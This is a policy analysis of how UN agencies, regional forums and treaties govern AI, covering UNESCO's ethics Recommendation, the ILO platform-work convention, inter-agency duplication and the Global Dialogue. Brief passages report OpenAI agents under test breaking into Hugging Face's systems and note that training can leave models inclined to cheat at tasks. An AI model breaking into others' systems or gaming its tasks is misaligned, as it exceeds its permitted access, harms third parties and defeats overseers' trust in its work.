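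Regional forums are a partial alternative to governing AI through the UN. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) describes a study of 327 documents from the African Union, the G20, APEC and ASEAN. The researchers found that these groups pursue similar aims, such as preventing bias, by different means, and concluded that countries do not need identical rules. However, the study covered policy documents and press releases, so it is better evidence of what the forums intended than of how well the rules work.

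Small groups also have no general advantage in making firm commitments. The G7 code and the Pax Silica declaration are both voluntary, as is the American scheme under which developers let the government examine frontier models before release. The main exceptions are the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The Act is probably the best argument for acting outside the UN, because it places binding duties on companies, which no UN agency has done for general-purpose AI. But the EU needed a shared court and a large market to produce it, and Pax Silica and WAICO have neither.

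### Governing without the two powers

The Scientific Panel's preliminary report puts the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. Any system for overseeing the training of frontier models would need the cooperation of both countries, above all the United States. China's support for the UN helps less than it seems to, because its diplomats emphasize access and sovereignty and have not offered to open Chinese data centres to inspectors.

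American companies are closer to the UN than the US government is. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic sit with heads of state on a commission that the ITU helped launch in July 2026. This gives the UN contact with the people who control much of the computing power. But the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and nothing suggests it will examine any company's AI models.

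The 191 UN member states other than the United States and China have some influence as customers. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. If enough governments set the same conditions for selling AI in their countries, companies would have a strong commercial reason to meet them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the Global Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China but could help other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica proposed starting with a minimum by 2027, which might include shared terms, comparable risk categories and a common format for reporting incidents.

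The UN could realistically do this without the US government's permission. It would risk retaliation or companies withholding their products, and Helberg has already warned the EU that its rules are driving American firms away. Rules for selling AI also apply only once a product is ready for sale, so they would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

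## Whether agency guidance and standards change conduct

Labour treaties, ethical principles and conditions for selling AI change conduct only if somebody acts on them. A text from a UN agency usually has to go through several people or organisations before anyone outside the UN behaves differently, and any of them can hold it up.

### The chain from text to conduct

Suppose UNESCO's members agree that people should know when software has made a decision about them. Before anyone is told, a parliament has to turn that agreement into a legal duty, for instance on the ministry that pays welfare benefits. The ministry then has to write the duty into its contract with a software company, unless the company adds the notice voluntarily. Conduct has changed only when claimants get the notice and officials correct mistakes they would otherwise have left alone.

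| Link | Evidence that it held | Common substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by the agency | A vote or an agreed text | None needed |
| Transfer into national law | A law or policy whose wording or drafting history leads back to the agency's text | Number of governments advised |
| Procurement or company practice | New contract terms, rejected bids, altered products | Number of officials trained |
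| Changed conduct | Fewer wrongful decisions than in similar places without the rule | Number of toolkits published |

Near-universal adoption of a text is weak evidence that it changes conduct, because some countries may fail to follow through at each later step. As a hypothetical example, if half the countries that adopted a text passed a law, half of those changed their contracts, and officials in half of those followed the new terms, conduct would change in one in eight of the adopting countries.

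A company can follow a technical standard even if no law requires it. A treaty still depends on governments to put it into practice, but those that ratify it have a legal duty to do so.

### The UNESCO Recommendation in national policy

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is the best example for tracing whether guidance changes conduct, because it is well known and has had five years to work. It covers 11 policy areas, including data, gender, labour and health, and has a chapter on monitoring. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), 193 countries signed up to it, though unlike a UNESCO convention it does not bind them. The Recommendation urges governments to involve companies but places no duty on the companies themselves.

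UNESCO's main tool for the second link is its Readiness Assessment Methodology, launched in December 2022. A national team collects data on the country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and infrastructure. It also consults people who work on AI and recommends changes. The consultations in India included more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*. UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission on science and technology that the assessment was under way in over 70 countries by November 2025. Other countries have joined since, including Kazakhstan in May 2026.

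UNESCO gave the commission some typical findings:

- In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, against 44% in cities, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.
- In South Africa, 15% of the population had basic computer skills, against a world average of roughly 44%.
- In Senegal, farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside.
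- In Chile, ministries did not coordinate clearly on the quality and sharing of data.

A ministry could use all of this, but much of it describes how ready a country is to use AI, and only the Chilean finding is mainly about governing it. The findings are also only a baseline. They would become evidence that UNESCO's work had an effect if UNESCO measured the same countries again some years later and found that the gaps had narrowed faster there than elsewhere.

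Which countries get an assessment depends partly on donors. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has paid for assessments in 15 countries and Japan for 24, and the European Commission is supporting work in 18. Governments also have to want an assessment, and those that do are probably more interested in AI policy than those that don't, so a simple comparison between the two groups would overstate UNESCO's effect.

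### What followed in Chile

Chile was the first country to finish the assessment, and it is the clearest case of a government acting afterwards. In May 2024 the government presented an updated national AI policy and a bill to regulate AI. UNESCO reports that the updated policy incorporated the assessment's results and that the bill's principles align with the Recommendation. Digital Watch's *Chile introduces updated national AI policy and new AI legislation* gives nearly the same account and adds that the assessment helped identify gaps in governance.

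UNESCO's role in Chile's policy update looks smaller given the order of events. Chile already had an AI policy from 2021. In its summary of the Chilean report, UNESCO credits the government with initiating the update and thanks it for inviting UNESCO to help. Chile would therefore probably have revised its policy without UNESCO, though perhaps with less attention to ethics.

It is even harder to credit UNESCO with the bill, which has no legal force until legislators pass it. The bill sorts AI systems into four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. The EU's AI Act has nearly the same levels, and the UNESCO Recommendation has none. The OECD's policy database describes a Chilean AI bill, possibly this one, as inspired by international standards such as the EU Act. A reasonable reading is that UNESCO influenced what the policy covers, while the bill's legal structure came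 from the EU.

### From policy to procurement and companies

For the third link, UNESCO has a separate tool, the *Ethical Impact Assessment*, which gives officials who buy AI systems questions to ask about whether a product fits the Recommendation. Procurement is a sensible place to intervene because a supplier that wants a government contract has a reason to answer. Good evidence that the assessment changes conduct would be a contract with new terms or a ministry's decision not to buy a system.

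Outsiders would struggle to find evidence that guidance and standards change conduct, even if it existed. Only 18% of countries require the government to disclose the algorithmic systems it uses, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's summary of its 2026 index of 135 countries. People outside government can't check how officials chose these systems if nobody publishes a list of them.

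There is more information about companies, and it is not encouraging. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation found that, of 3,000 companies, 44% had an AI strategy but only 10% had publicly committed to following any AI governance framework (Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*). The project also lets companies compare their practices with the Recommendation. That may prompt some to improve, but one round of data cannot show whether it has.

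Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to the question of influence. In a survey run with the consulting firm McKinsey, business leaders named the rules that affect their decisions about responsible AI:

| Text | Kind | Companies influenced, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | Law | 60% |
| EU AI Act | Law | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary management standard | 36% |
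| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US government guidance | 33% |
| US presidential order on AI | Executive order | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | Soft law | 16% |

The survey's list included no UN text, so a manager who followed UNESCO could only have chosen "Other", which 4% did. UNESCO's influence could be larger than that, because people tend to ignore catch-all answers and the survey left out China. But it would be surprising if the UNESCO Recommendation did much better than its nearest equivalent, the OECD Principles, whose share fell from 21% to 16% in a year.

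The voluntary texts in the middle of the table matter more for the argument about soft law. More than a third of companies said that ISO/IEC 42001 affected them, although no treaty requires it. The standard is written for companies and describes procedures that an auditor can check, so a company that follows it can show customers a certificate. Following a recommendation to governments brings no such reward. Being general and addressed to governments may therefore limit UNESCO's text more than its lack of legal force does.

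### Independent measures of influence

Two independent projects track countries' AI policies against several texts, including UNESCO's Recommendation. The index by the Global Center, a South African think tank, uses one local researcher per country. Its methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), matches UNESCO's policy areas with things the researchers can look for, such as laws on impact assessment or data protection, but has no match for development and international cooperation. The other project, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, has counted implementation of the Recommendation in its country assessments since 2022.

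Neither design can isolate UNESCO's effect. The Global Center built its indicators from the UNESCO and OECD texts together, so a country that copied the OECD would look the same as one that followed UNESCO. CAIDP counts implementation as one mark of a good government and does not assess what the government would have done without the Recommendation. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) did call UNESCO's efforts key to building countries' capacity, a favourable judgment from outside the UN. But that judgment concerns capacity, and the Center found in the same edition that AI governance was "more theoretical than practical".

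The 2026 index is most useful for showing the gap between adopting a policy and carrying it out. Its researchers looked separately for a policy and for signs that the government was implementing it, such as a budget, an oversight body or a monitoring system. They found such signs in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the global South. In Africa, ethics and sustainability had the widest policy coverage of any subject, but governments were implementing only about 20% of those policies, compared with about 66% of policies on labour and skills.

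Ethics is UNESCO's subject, so this is a bad sign for the Recommendation, but it doesn't prove that it failed. Training courses are cheaper and more popular than oversight bodies, so governments would probably have started with them whatever UNESCO did. Even the 20% figure covers institutions and budgets, and nobody in this research measured whether a welfare office or a police force treated people differently.

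### Other agencies' texts in 2026

In January 2024, the WHO published guidance on large multimodal models, which are general-purpose models that handle text, images and other kinds of data. The guidance makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and health providers, including independent audits after a model's release. The recommendations are only advice, but health has an advantage over ethics in general because most countries with advanced hospitals already have a medical products regulator that could adopt them. Evidence of changed conduct would be regulators citing the guidance when they approve or refuse a product, or hospitals including it in their purchasing terms.

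ITU standards reach companies more directly, and one ITU group working on multimedia has published over 150 that relate to AI. The ITU's December 2025 report to a working group of its Council includes figures such as 253 people trained in 16 Asian and Pacific countries and 43,000 members of an online matching platform, but not how many companies use the standards. Companies certainly use some of them, because phones and networks have to work together. Developers don't have that incentive to follow a standard on trustworthiness, since a chatbot runs equally well without it, so someone else has to insist that they do.

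The ILO's convention on platform work is firmer, and its text shows how a treaty can regulate conduct and where it can leave gaps. Human Rights Watch reports that delegates adopted it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each country has four delegates, two for the government and one each for employers and workers. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and the UK and Chile were among those that abstained.

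American opposition matters less for this convention than it would for frontier AI. The text published by the ILO requires a government that ratifies the convention to apply it to platforms operating and people working on its territory. An American delivery company would have to explain its automated decisions to couriers in any ratifying country, wherever it trained its software. Ratifying governments must also report to the ILO on how they apply the convention, and none can withdraw until ten years after it first comes into force.

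However, a government may exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if it gives its reasons, and platforms have to review a suspended account only "as appropriate". The conference ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation that would have explained such phrases, so national officials and courts will have to decide what they mean. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), an early legal analysis, likewise concludes that the treaty's practical effect will depend on how it is interpreted.

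Countries have to ratify the ILO convention before it can change conduct. Three months after the vote, unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their labour minister for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a report by the construction union federation BWI. Even after ratification, the effect will be hard to see in some places. EU countries already had until 2 December 2026 to put a directive with similar rules on automated management into national law, so their platforms would have had to change without the ILO.

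The UN's shipping and aviation agencies, the IMO and ICAO, have the strongest means of changing conduct but have hardly used them on AI yet. The country whose flag a ship flies certifies it under the IMO's treaties, and inspectors in foreign ports can detain a ship that does not comply. The IMO's code for autonomous ships will be enforced this way only once it becomes mandatory, and ICAO has only begun to examine AI.

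| Text | Status in late 2026 | Who has to act next |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Voluntary | Parliaments and procurement officials |
| WHO guidance on large multimodal models | Voluntary | Health regulators, hospitals, developers |
| ITU standards on AI | Voluntary | Companies and their customers |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Adopted, not in force | Governments, by ratifying |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | In effect, voluntary | IMO members, by making it mandatory |
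| ICAO work on AI | Early examination | ICAO's own members |

### Why it is hard to know who caused what

A government writing an AI policy today can draw on several models. The OECD Recommendation is two years older than UNESCO's, has 47 adherents and served as the basis for the G20's principles. The EU Act offers ready-made legal text. Some governments have also had a second UN assessment, from UNDP, whose *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of its own national studies, with ten more under way. Most of these documents recommend fairness, transparency and human oversight, so a new law that mentions all three could be based on any of them or have been written independently.

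The agencies' own reporting adds little evidence about conduct, because it counts activities and assistance rather than their effects. In 2024, UNESCO counted 60 countries it had helped to put the Recommendation into laws and policies. The United Nations' *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes* (2026), the Secretary-General's yearly review of digital cooperation, mentions more than 200 conference sessions, a database with over 19,000 entries, and a record 973 submissions for a set of prizes. An innocent explanation is that agencies control how many workshops they hold but not what parliaments do next, so workshops are what they can reliably promise donors.

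Voluntary reporting by governments also has limits. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on open science at the same conference as its recommendation on AI, and 77 countries had reported on the open science one by 2025, according to Japan's National Diet Library. That is about 40% of UNESCO's members, and the countries that had done least were presumably the least likely to report.

A better study is possible and would not be especially expensive. Countries began their readiness assessments at different times between 2022 and 2026, and UNESCO already has the list of countries and dates. Researchers could compare countries that went early with those that signed up later. Both groups wanted an assessment, so this would remove much of the bias that comes from countries choosing to take part. Researchers could also search new laws for wording that appears only in UNESCO's text, and ask the drafters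 which documents they consulted. To find out whether conduct changed, they would need records of complaints or appeals from before and after.

### Whether soft law works anyway

Defenders of soft law say that this test is too demanding, because recommendations work slowly and indirectly. One of their arguments is that soft law supplies a shared vocabulary. The best example is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the EU adopted in its AI Act, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. That definition, from a non-binding document, now helps determine which companies have legal duties. UNESCO has had a milder success of this kind in Latin America and the Caribbean, where governments expressly aligned themselves with its principles in the Santiago Declaration, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

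The OECD example is strong evidence that soft law can work, but not that the UN's soft law does. Legislators adopted the OECD's definition of AI because they needed one and could copy it word for word. The UNESCO text is mostly values, which governments can repeat in a declaration and then apply as they like.

Another argument is that recommendations serve as templates for states with few experts. A ministry with two people working on AI cannot draft a policy from scratch, and it may trust UNESCO more than a foreign company or a great power. The Global Center's figures give this some support. Policies in the global South covered an average of 2.5 of its topics in the first edition and 4.7 in the second. The Center presents this as an 88% increase, against 35% in the global North. But the North added more topics, going from 8.2 to 11.1, and its governments presumably relied less on UNESCO's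 help. If so, much of the growth in the South would reflect a worldwide rush to write AI policies after chatbots became popular.

The templates also mostly produce more soft law. In the global South, 78% of the policies that the Center counted are non-binding, compared with 42% in the North. This may be an early stage before binding laws, or a published strategy may satisfy donors and voters and so remove the pressure to pass a law. The available figures are consistent with both explanations.

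The third defence of soft law is that it is a first step to treaties. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force in 1948, but governments later turned most of it into two treaties, which came into force 28 years later, in 1976. The IMO has planned a shorter version of the same route for autonomous ships. The IMO's plan is probably the best use of soft law on AI so far, because it sets dates and the code will bind the same people who try it out.

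By contrast, the ILO's governing body put platform work on the agenda in 2023, and its conference adopted a binding treaty three years later without first passing a recommendation on the subject. Governments that wanted a treaty negotiated one directly. Where governments do not want a treaty, as seems to be the case for AI ethics in general, another non-binding text is unlikely to bring one much closer.

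## Whether the agencies coordinate or duplicate one another

A ministry that wants UN advice on AI may find several agencies offering it. Whether that is a problem depends on how coherent their work is. Agencies contradict one another when a government cannot follow the advice of both, and they duplicate one another when two teams do work that one could have done. So far there is a fair amount of evidence of duplication and very little of contradiction.

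### The coordinating bodies

The Chief Executives Board, where the agency heads meet, has discussed AI since 2017. Its programmes committee created the temporary Inter-Agency Working Group in October 2020. According to the Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, the group's terms of reference gave it four jobs: exchanging information, strengthening the agencies' own expertise, complementing existing efforts, and helping agencies cooperate on training for governments. None of these lets the group tell an agency to stop a piece of work or decide which of two agencies should do it.

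The group's main products are the UN's ten AI principles, the White Paper and the online directory of projects. They help agencies find out what others are doing, but none of them divides the work among the agencies.

The group's present standing is unclear. In October 2024 the programmes committee extended it for 12 months and asked for a few practical outputs. A year later the committee ended the group's mandate, because the committee's subgroups are temporary and deal with internal matters. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* describes the change as a transition into "a stable institutional coordination mechanism", with the ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat. The group has continued to operate. In its December 2025 review of digital policy, the General Assembly asked the group to map the UN's capacity-building work on AI, and by March 2026 the ITU counted over 60 entities in it.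 But the ITU names no committee that now supervises the group, so the ITU and UNESCO, two of the agencies most active in AI, appear to be running the group that coordinates the others.

The same review strengthened the UN Group on the Information Society, which dates from 2005 and follows up the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on internet access and digital development. The group has 31 UN organizations as members and 21 observers. In *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), published by DENIC, Germany's internet domain registry, the internet scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter reports that the Assembly asked the group to become more agile and admit more UN entities. In April 2026, he writes, the group presented a road map that goes through individual activities under WSIS and the Global Digital Compact to keep them from overlapping.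 In May the group set up a consultation group of 15 to 20 people from governments, companies, civil society and other communities. The road map is more specific than most UN coordination documents, but it should be judged by whether any agency drops an activity because of it.

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in New York replaced the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy in January 2025. It advises the UN's leaders, oversees work on the Global Digital Compact and tries to improve coordination on digital matters. *AI Governance Beyond 2025* (Goel, Nilkanth and Singh, 2025) finds that the office has political influence but relies on other agencies for technical knowledge, while the ITU has the knowledge but decides slowly, by consensus.

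| Body | What it coordinates | The ITU's role |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | AI work across the UN | Secretariat, with UNESCO |
| UN Group on the Information Society | Follow-up to WSIS | Heads the secretariat |
| AI subgroup of the Working Group on Digital Technologies | AI under the 2024 Pact for the Future | Co-chair |
| Joint secretariat of the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Support for both | Member |
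| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | The Global Digital Compact and digital policy generally | Separate from the ITU |

The management committee also has a task force on the agencies' own use of AI. Many bodies now coordinate work in the field, although no one is in charge of it.

The ITU's presence in most of them probably helps, since the same officials can carry information from one to another. But the ITU also runs its own AI summit, courses and readiness tool, and it has little reason to recommend that governments use another agency's instead. One person Goel and colleagues interviewed said that China's growing influence in the ITU had reduced some Western participants' trust in it.

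### Overlaps on record

Overlap is easiest to document in readiness assessments. UNESCO and the UN Development Programme both assess individual countries, in some cases the same ones. The ITU has a readiness framework, and the International Monetary Fund publishes an AI Preparedness Index. In 2025, UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, launched a programme that helps developing countries assess whether their trade and innovation policies are ready for AI. The agencies know about the overlap. Slides published by UNCTAD list "AI Readiness Tools" among the working group's joint efforts, but the separate tools still exist.

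UNESCO's and the ITU's tools have similar names, but they differ on most points:

| Item | UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology | ITU's AI Readiness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A whole country | The use of AI in particular fields |
| What it examines | Laws, society and culture, science and education, the economy, infrastructure | How far a field has integrated AI, and which factors matter most there |
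| Evidence | National data and consultations | Use cases and input from participants around the world |
| Result | Recommendations to the government | Guidance on adopting AI and building skills |

UNESCO's assessment mostly covers the country as a whole, while the ITU's mostly covers how to make AI work in particular sectors, such as farming or health. A government could sensibly want both. Both presumably require information about networks, data and skills, so officials may have to supply some of it twice. The UN Development Programme's studies are more likely than the ITU's assessment to duplicate UNESCO's, because they also cover whole countries. If the agencies agreed on one shared set of background data, they would avoid much of the waste and each could keep its own tool.

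The agencies' meetings also overlap. On 10 July 2025, the ITU and 53 other UN entities held an "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarizes the event. Less than seven weeks later, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session was also in Geneva. The ITU then offered its summary as material for the new dialogue. This was a reasonable way to preserve the work, but foreign ministries could understandably confuse the two events.

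Organizers have at least reduced travel costs. The Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and the annual WSIS Forum all took place in Geneva between 6 and 10 July 2026, according to IISD, so a small delegation could attend all three on one trip.

The Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to anyone interested in internet policy, also works on AI. It has had a policy network on AI since 2023 and made AI one of its four main topics in 2026. Its advisory group and the Scientific Panel each have 40 members. Kleinwächter found hardly any connection between the two groups except Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, who helped lead another of the Forum's bodies. In May 2026 a European internet conference proposed that the two groups exchange non-voting liaisons, which would require almost no resources, but the advisory group left the idea for a later date.

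Work can also overlap within a single agency. In 2025 the ITU reviewed its AI work and found over 100 activities, with more than 40 staff acting as AI "curators". Reviewers considered whether to expand, keep or end each activity. The ITU reports that it then grouped its work under three headings, which makes the programme easier to follow but does not by itself end any of the activities.

### Why contradictions are rarer

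It is hard to find two UN agencies giving governments incompatible instructions on AI, partly because the agencies borrow from one another. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Artificial intelligence*, the programmes committee approved a joint UN contribution to UNESCO's ethics Recommendation while UNESCO's experts were still drafting it. After UNESCO adopted the text, the working group turned it into the principles for the UN's own AI. This is probably the best example of the coordination bodies working as intended, though texts as general as these seldom conflict even without coordination.

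Technical standards can contradict one another because they are precise. The ITU, together with ISO and IEC, two other international standards bodies, has built a database of over 800 AI standards and related publications. The Advisory Body had asked for something like this in 2024 as part of its plan to improve coordination, and the standards bodies built it without waiting for a new UN office. An engineer can use the database to find where two standards define a term differently, but someone still has to persuade one of the committees to change its definition.

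Contradictions will become more likely as rules become firmer. In a hypothetical case, the ILO's convention might lead delivery platforms to keep detailed records to explain automated decisions to couriers, while UN privacy advice encouraged them to delete the same records. A national regulator could settle this by setting a time limit, but nobody at the UN could decide which text took precedence.

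So the current lack of contradiction among the agencies is only modest evidence that their work is coherent. Duplication is the more immediate problem, mainly for officials in small governments, who have to answer the questionnaires and attend the meetings.

### Scarce experts and coordination fatigue

Goel and colleagues' study is a master's student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. It draws on published documents and three interviews from March and April 2025, with a trade law researcher, a UN agency official with more than sixteen years' experience, and an independent consultant. Three people cannot represent the UN, and the students acknowledge that their selection may have left out some views.

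The most common complaint in the interviews was that agencies lack their own AI experts. Most of the relevant staff joined to do other work, and retraining has been uneven. If several agencies compete for the same few specialists, each ends up with too few. The agency official called this a considerable limitation on the UN's ability to deal with new technology.

The students also report "coordination fatigue". The official said that the UN often praises cooperation between agencies but rarely measures what it achieves. This criticism is believable because the official had coordinated an agency's AI work across its field offices, and it fits the working group's published record, which consists of documents and a directory. The students recommend that UN bodies coordinate through a light framework rather than centralise their AI work. That could help, provided the framework replaces some existing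 meetings.

The UN's own leadership, the Chief Executives Board (2024), also warned that agencies building AI tools separately risked duplicating effort and missing chances to share. The warning concerned the UN's internal use of AI, where pooling is easiest because the agencies all need similar software. Pooling advice to governments is harder, since each agency wants credit from the ministries and donors it works with.

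### UN80 and the budget cuts

In March 2025 Secretary-General Guterres launched UN80, a reform programme meant to cut costs and simplify the UN. One part reviewed mandates, the instructions that member states give to UN bodies. Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025) reports that several UN entities cite the same mandates to justify separate programmes and budgets, and that over 85% of mandates have no provision for review or termination.

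AI seems to fit this pattern. The ITU's members alone have adopted three resolutions that the ITU cites as the basis for its AI work, one at each of three conferences between 2022 and 2025. UNESCO's board and the General Assembly have adopted their own decisions. Governments often ask for the same thing in several places, so it is unfair to blame duplication only on ambitious agencies.

The UN80 mandate review covered only how member states create mandates and how the UN carries them out and reviews them. It did not assess whether any particular mandate was worth keeping. So although UN80 has given good reasons to suspect duplication in AI, the review did not establish which AI programmes should merge or close.

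UN80's plans for AI mostly concern the UN's own tools. Global Issues' *UN80 Initiative enters 'delivery phase'* (2026) describes a shared platform to speed up the use of digital and AI tools, alongside a single public site for UN data. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), an opinion article, argues that UN80 is the obvious means of overseeing the companies that supply frontier AI. That would take UN80 well beyond internal administration, and it is doubtful that a cost-cutting programme could win the necessary support from the United States and China.

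The UN's claims of progress against fragmentation call for some caution. The United Nations' *Progress Report* (2026), published in May, says that common purpose has won out over fragmented interests in the reform effort. A month earlier, a UN official working on the technology part of UN80 had listed fragmentation, funding and complicated governance as main bottlenecks. Her account is more convincing because she was describing a practical obstacle, while the UN was reporting its own success. MOPAN's *Multilateral effectiveness in a shifting landscape*, from a network of governments that assesses international organizations, also calls fragmentation the central obstacle across the multilateral system.

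Budget cuts could in principle force agencies to combine their AI work, but MOPAN's analysis suggests that when donors cut abruptly and without consulting one another, organizations are likely to favour short-term outputs and oversight is likely to suffer. In AI, that might mean more workshops and fewer checks on whether they worked. Agencies might also compete harder for donors' money, since those that lose regular income need new projects to replace it.

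The same dependence gives donors leverage that the working group lacks, and they could use it to reduce duplication. Japan, for example, has paid for both UNESCO readiness assessments and an ITU training project in Asia and the Pacific. It could require the two agencies to share data and plan their work together in any country where both are active.

### What the first Global Dialogue added

The Global Dialogue gives all member states a place to compare what the agencies and other forums are doing. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries at the first session, in July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars, gives nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants, while CADE gives more than 3,000 participants. All 193 member states were invited. Even the lower country count is far above the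 membership of the G7 or the OECD.

Many participants wanted the Dialogue to improve coordination in the field. The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) asked the Dialogue to identify ways to align the AI summits, WSIS, the Internet Governance Forum, a UN working group on data and the OECD's AI partnership. The programme gave this subject 90 minutes in the last working session, which the United Nations described as a "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how the discussions and initiatives complement one another.

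In the written submissions, governments chose capacity-building most often and most other groups chose safety, but the split may be narrower than this suggests. The questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its submission, let each respondent choose up to four themes, so a government could choose both. The ranking therefore does not show that governments think safety is unimportant.

The Co-Chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. As the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out, they saw agreement emerging on four points:

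- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide who benefits, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together and make existing initiatives more coherent.

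Hardly any government would object to these points in public, so agreement on them is little evidence of coherence. Agreement on the third also hides a difference between governments. According to an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the national statements of Türkiye, Japan and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, made no reference to human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on international human rights law. Leaving a subject out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition, and Japan is an unlikely opponent. But the agencies will find it hard to agree on detailed rules if their member states start from such different positions.

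The scholars were more hopeful about access to AI technology, which came up repeatedly in the statements and fits the UN's development work. They thought it could produce actual commitments. If so, the Dialogue's first practical effect may be on training and computing power. Several agencies already compete in those areas, so simply discussing who should do what could help.

Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five civil society coalitions wrote together, calls the Dialogue's first session a welcome beginning but says that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly. It also says that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part and that discussion of human rights varied from one theme to another. The coalitions asked for help with visas, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and stronger links with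 the AI summits. They also wanted the Dialogue to work with existing bodies on AI's environmental effects, so that the subject does not end up in a separate process.

Their complaint about direct exchange matters for coordination. Governments can read one another's prepared statements without travelling to Geneva. A meeting is worth the trip when conversation lets officials discover that they are paying for the same project twice, or lets a ministry tell two agencies that their advice overlaps.

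### The second session and after

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. Its Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job than their predecessors because they need agreement on "common understandings" in time for the Global Digital Compact review in September 2027.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the main difficulty is that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. It identifies child protection as one theme for cooperation. This looks like a sensible place to start because it has wide public support and would be a good test of coordination, since UNESCO, UNICEF, the ITU and the human rights office could all claim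 the subject.

*Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), a second article by the same author, suggests using the Scientific Panel's work to guide the consultations. Shared evidence could help governments choose priorities, but it would help less in deciding which agency should act on them, because that depends on mandates and money. The first Co-Chairs also noted that views still differ on the "institutional forms" of AI governance.

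A useful result in New York would be modest, such as one set of background data for all readiness assessments or a named lead agency for each kind of training. The Dialogue cannot impose either, but the governments that attend it also sit on the agencies' governing bodies, where they could vote for the same arrangement and adjust the budgets to match. A foreign ministry would first have to persuade the officials responsible for education, labour and telecommunications in its own government, and no UN body can do that coordination for it.

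The General Assembly has mandated no session after May 2027, so there may be little time to build on the results of the New York session. The separate series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park already has hosts for its next two meetings, Geneva in 2027 and Abu Dhabi in 2028.

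## Whether any agency covers general-purpose and frontier AI

Coordination can only improve work that some agency already does, and it is not obvious that any agency is responsible for general-purpose and frontier AI. The relevant tests here are therefore coverage and gap-filling.

### Uses and models

Most UN mandates cover activities such as treating patients or moving goods, so they apply to a general-purpose model only when it is used in a setting such as a hospital or a port. By then, the developer has trained and tested the model, often used it internally, and released it. Other firms may also have built products on it.

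Some hazards arise before a model is used in any sector. Training can leave a model with a tendency to cheat at its tasks, which will remain in every sector where the model is used. A thief can copy a model from the developer's computers. An agent under test can damage someone else's systems before the company has sold anything. No patient, passenger or courier is involved at that point, so no sector agency has an obvious reason to ask questions.

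Sector mandates can also fail to cover some uses of AI in their own field. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its preliminary report that health workers use general-purpose AI for paperwork, while one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. A health ministry can tell its hospitals which software to use, but it has much less control over someone at home asking a chatbot about chest pain, particularly if the company never sold the chatbot as a medical device.

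The argument from stages has limits, since the UNECE's rules for driverless vehicles extend to the design stage. But those rules work at that stage because a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a car, and no comparable approval exists for training a language model.

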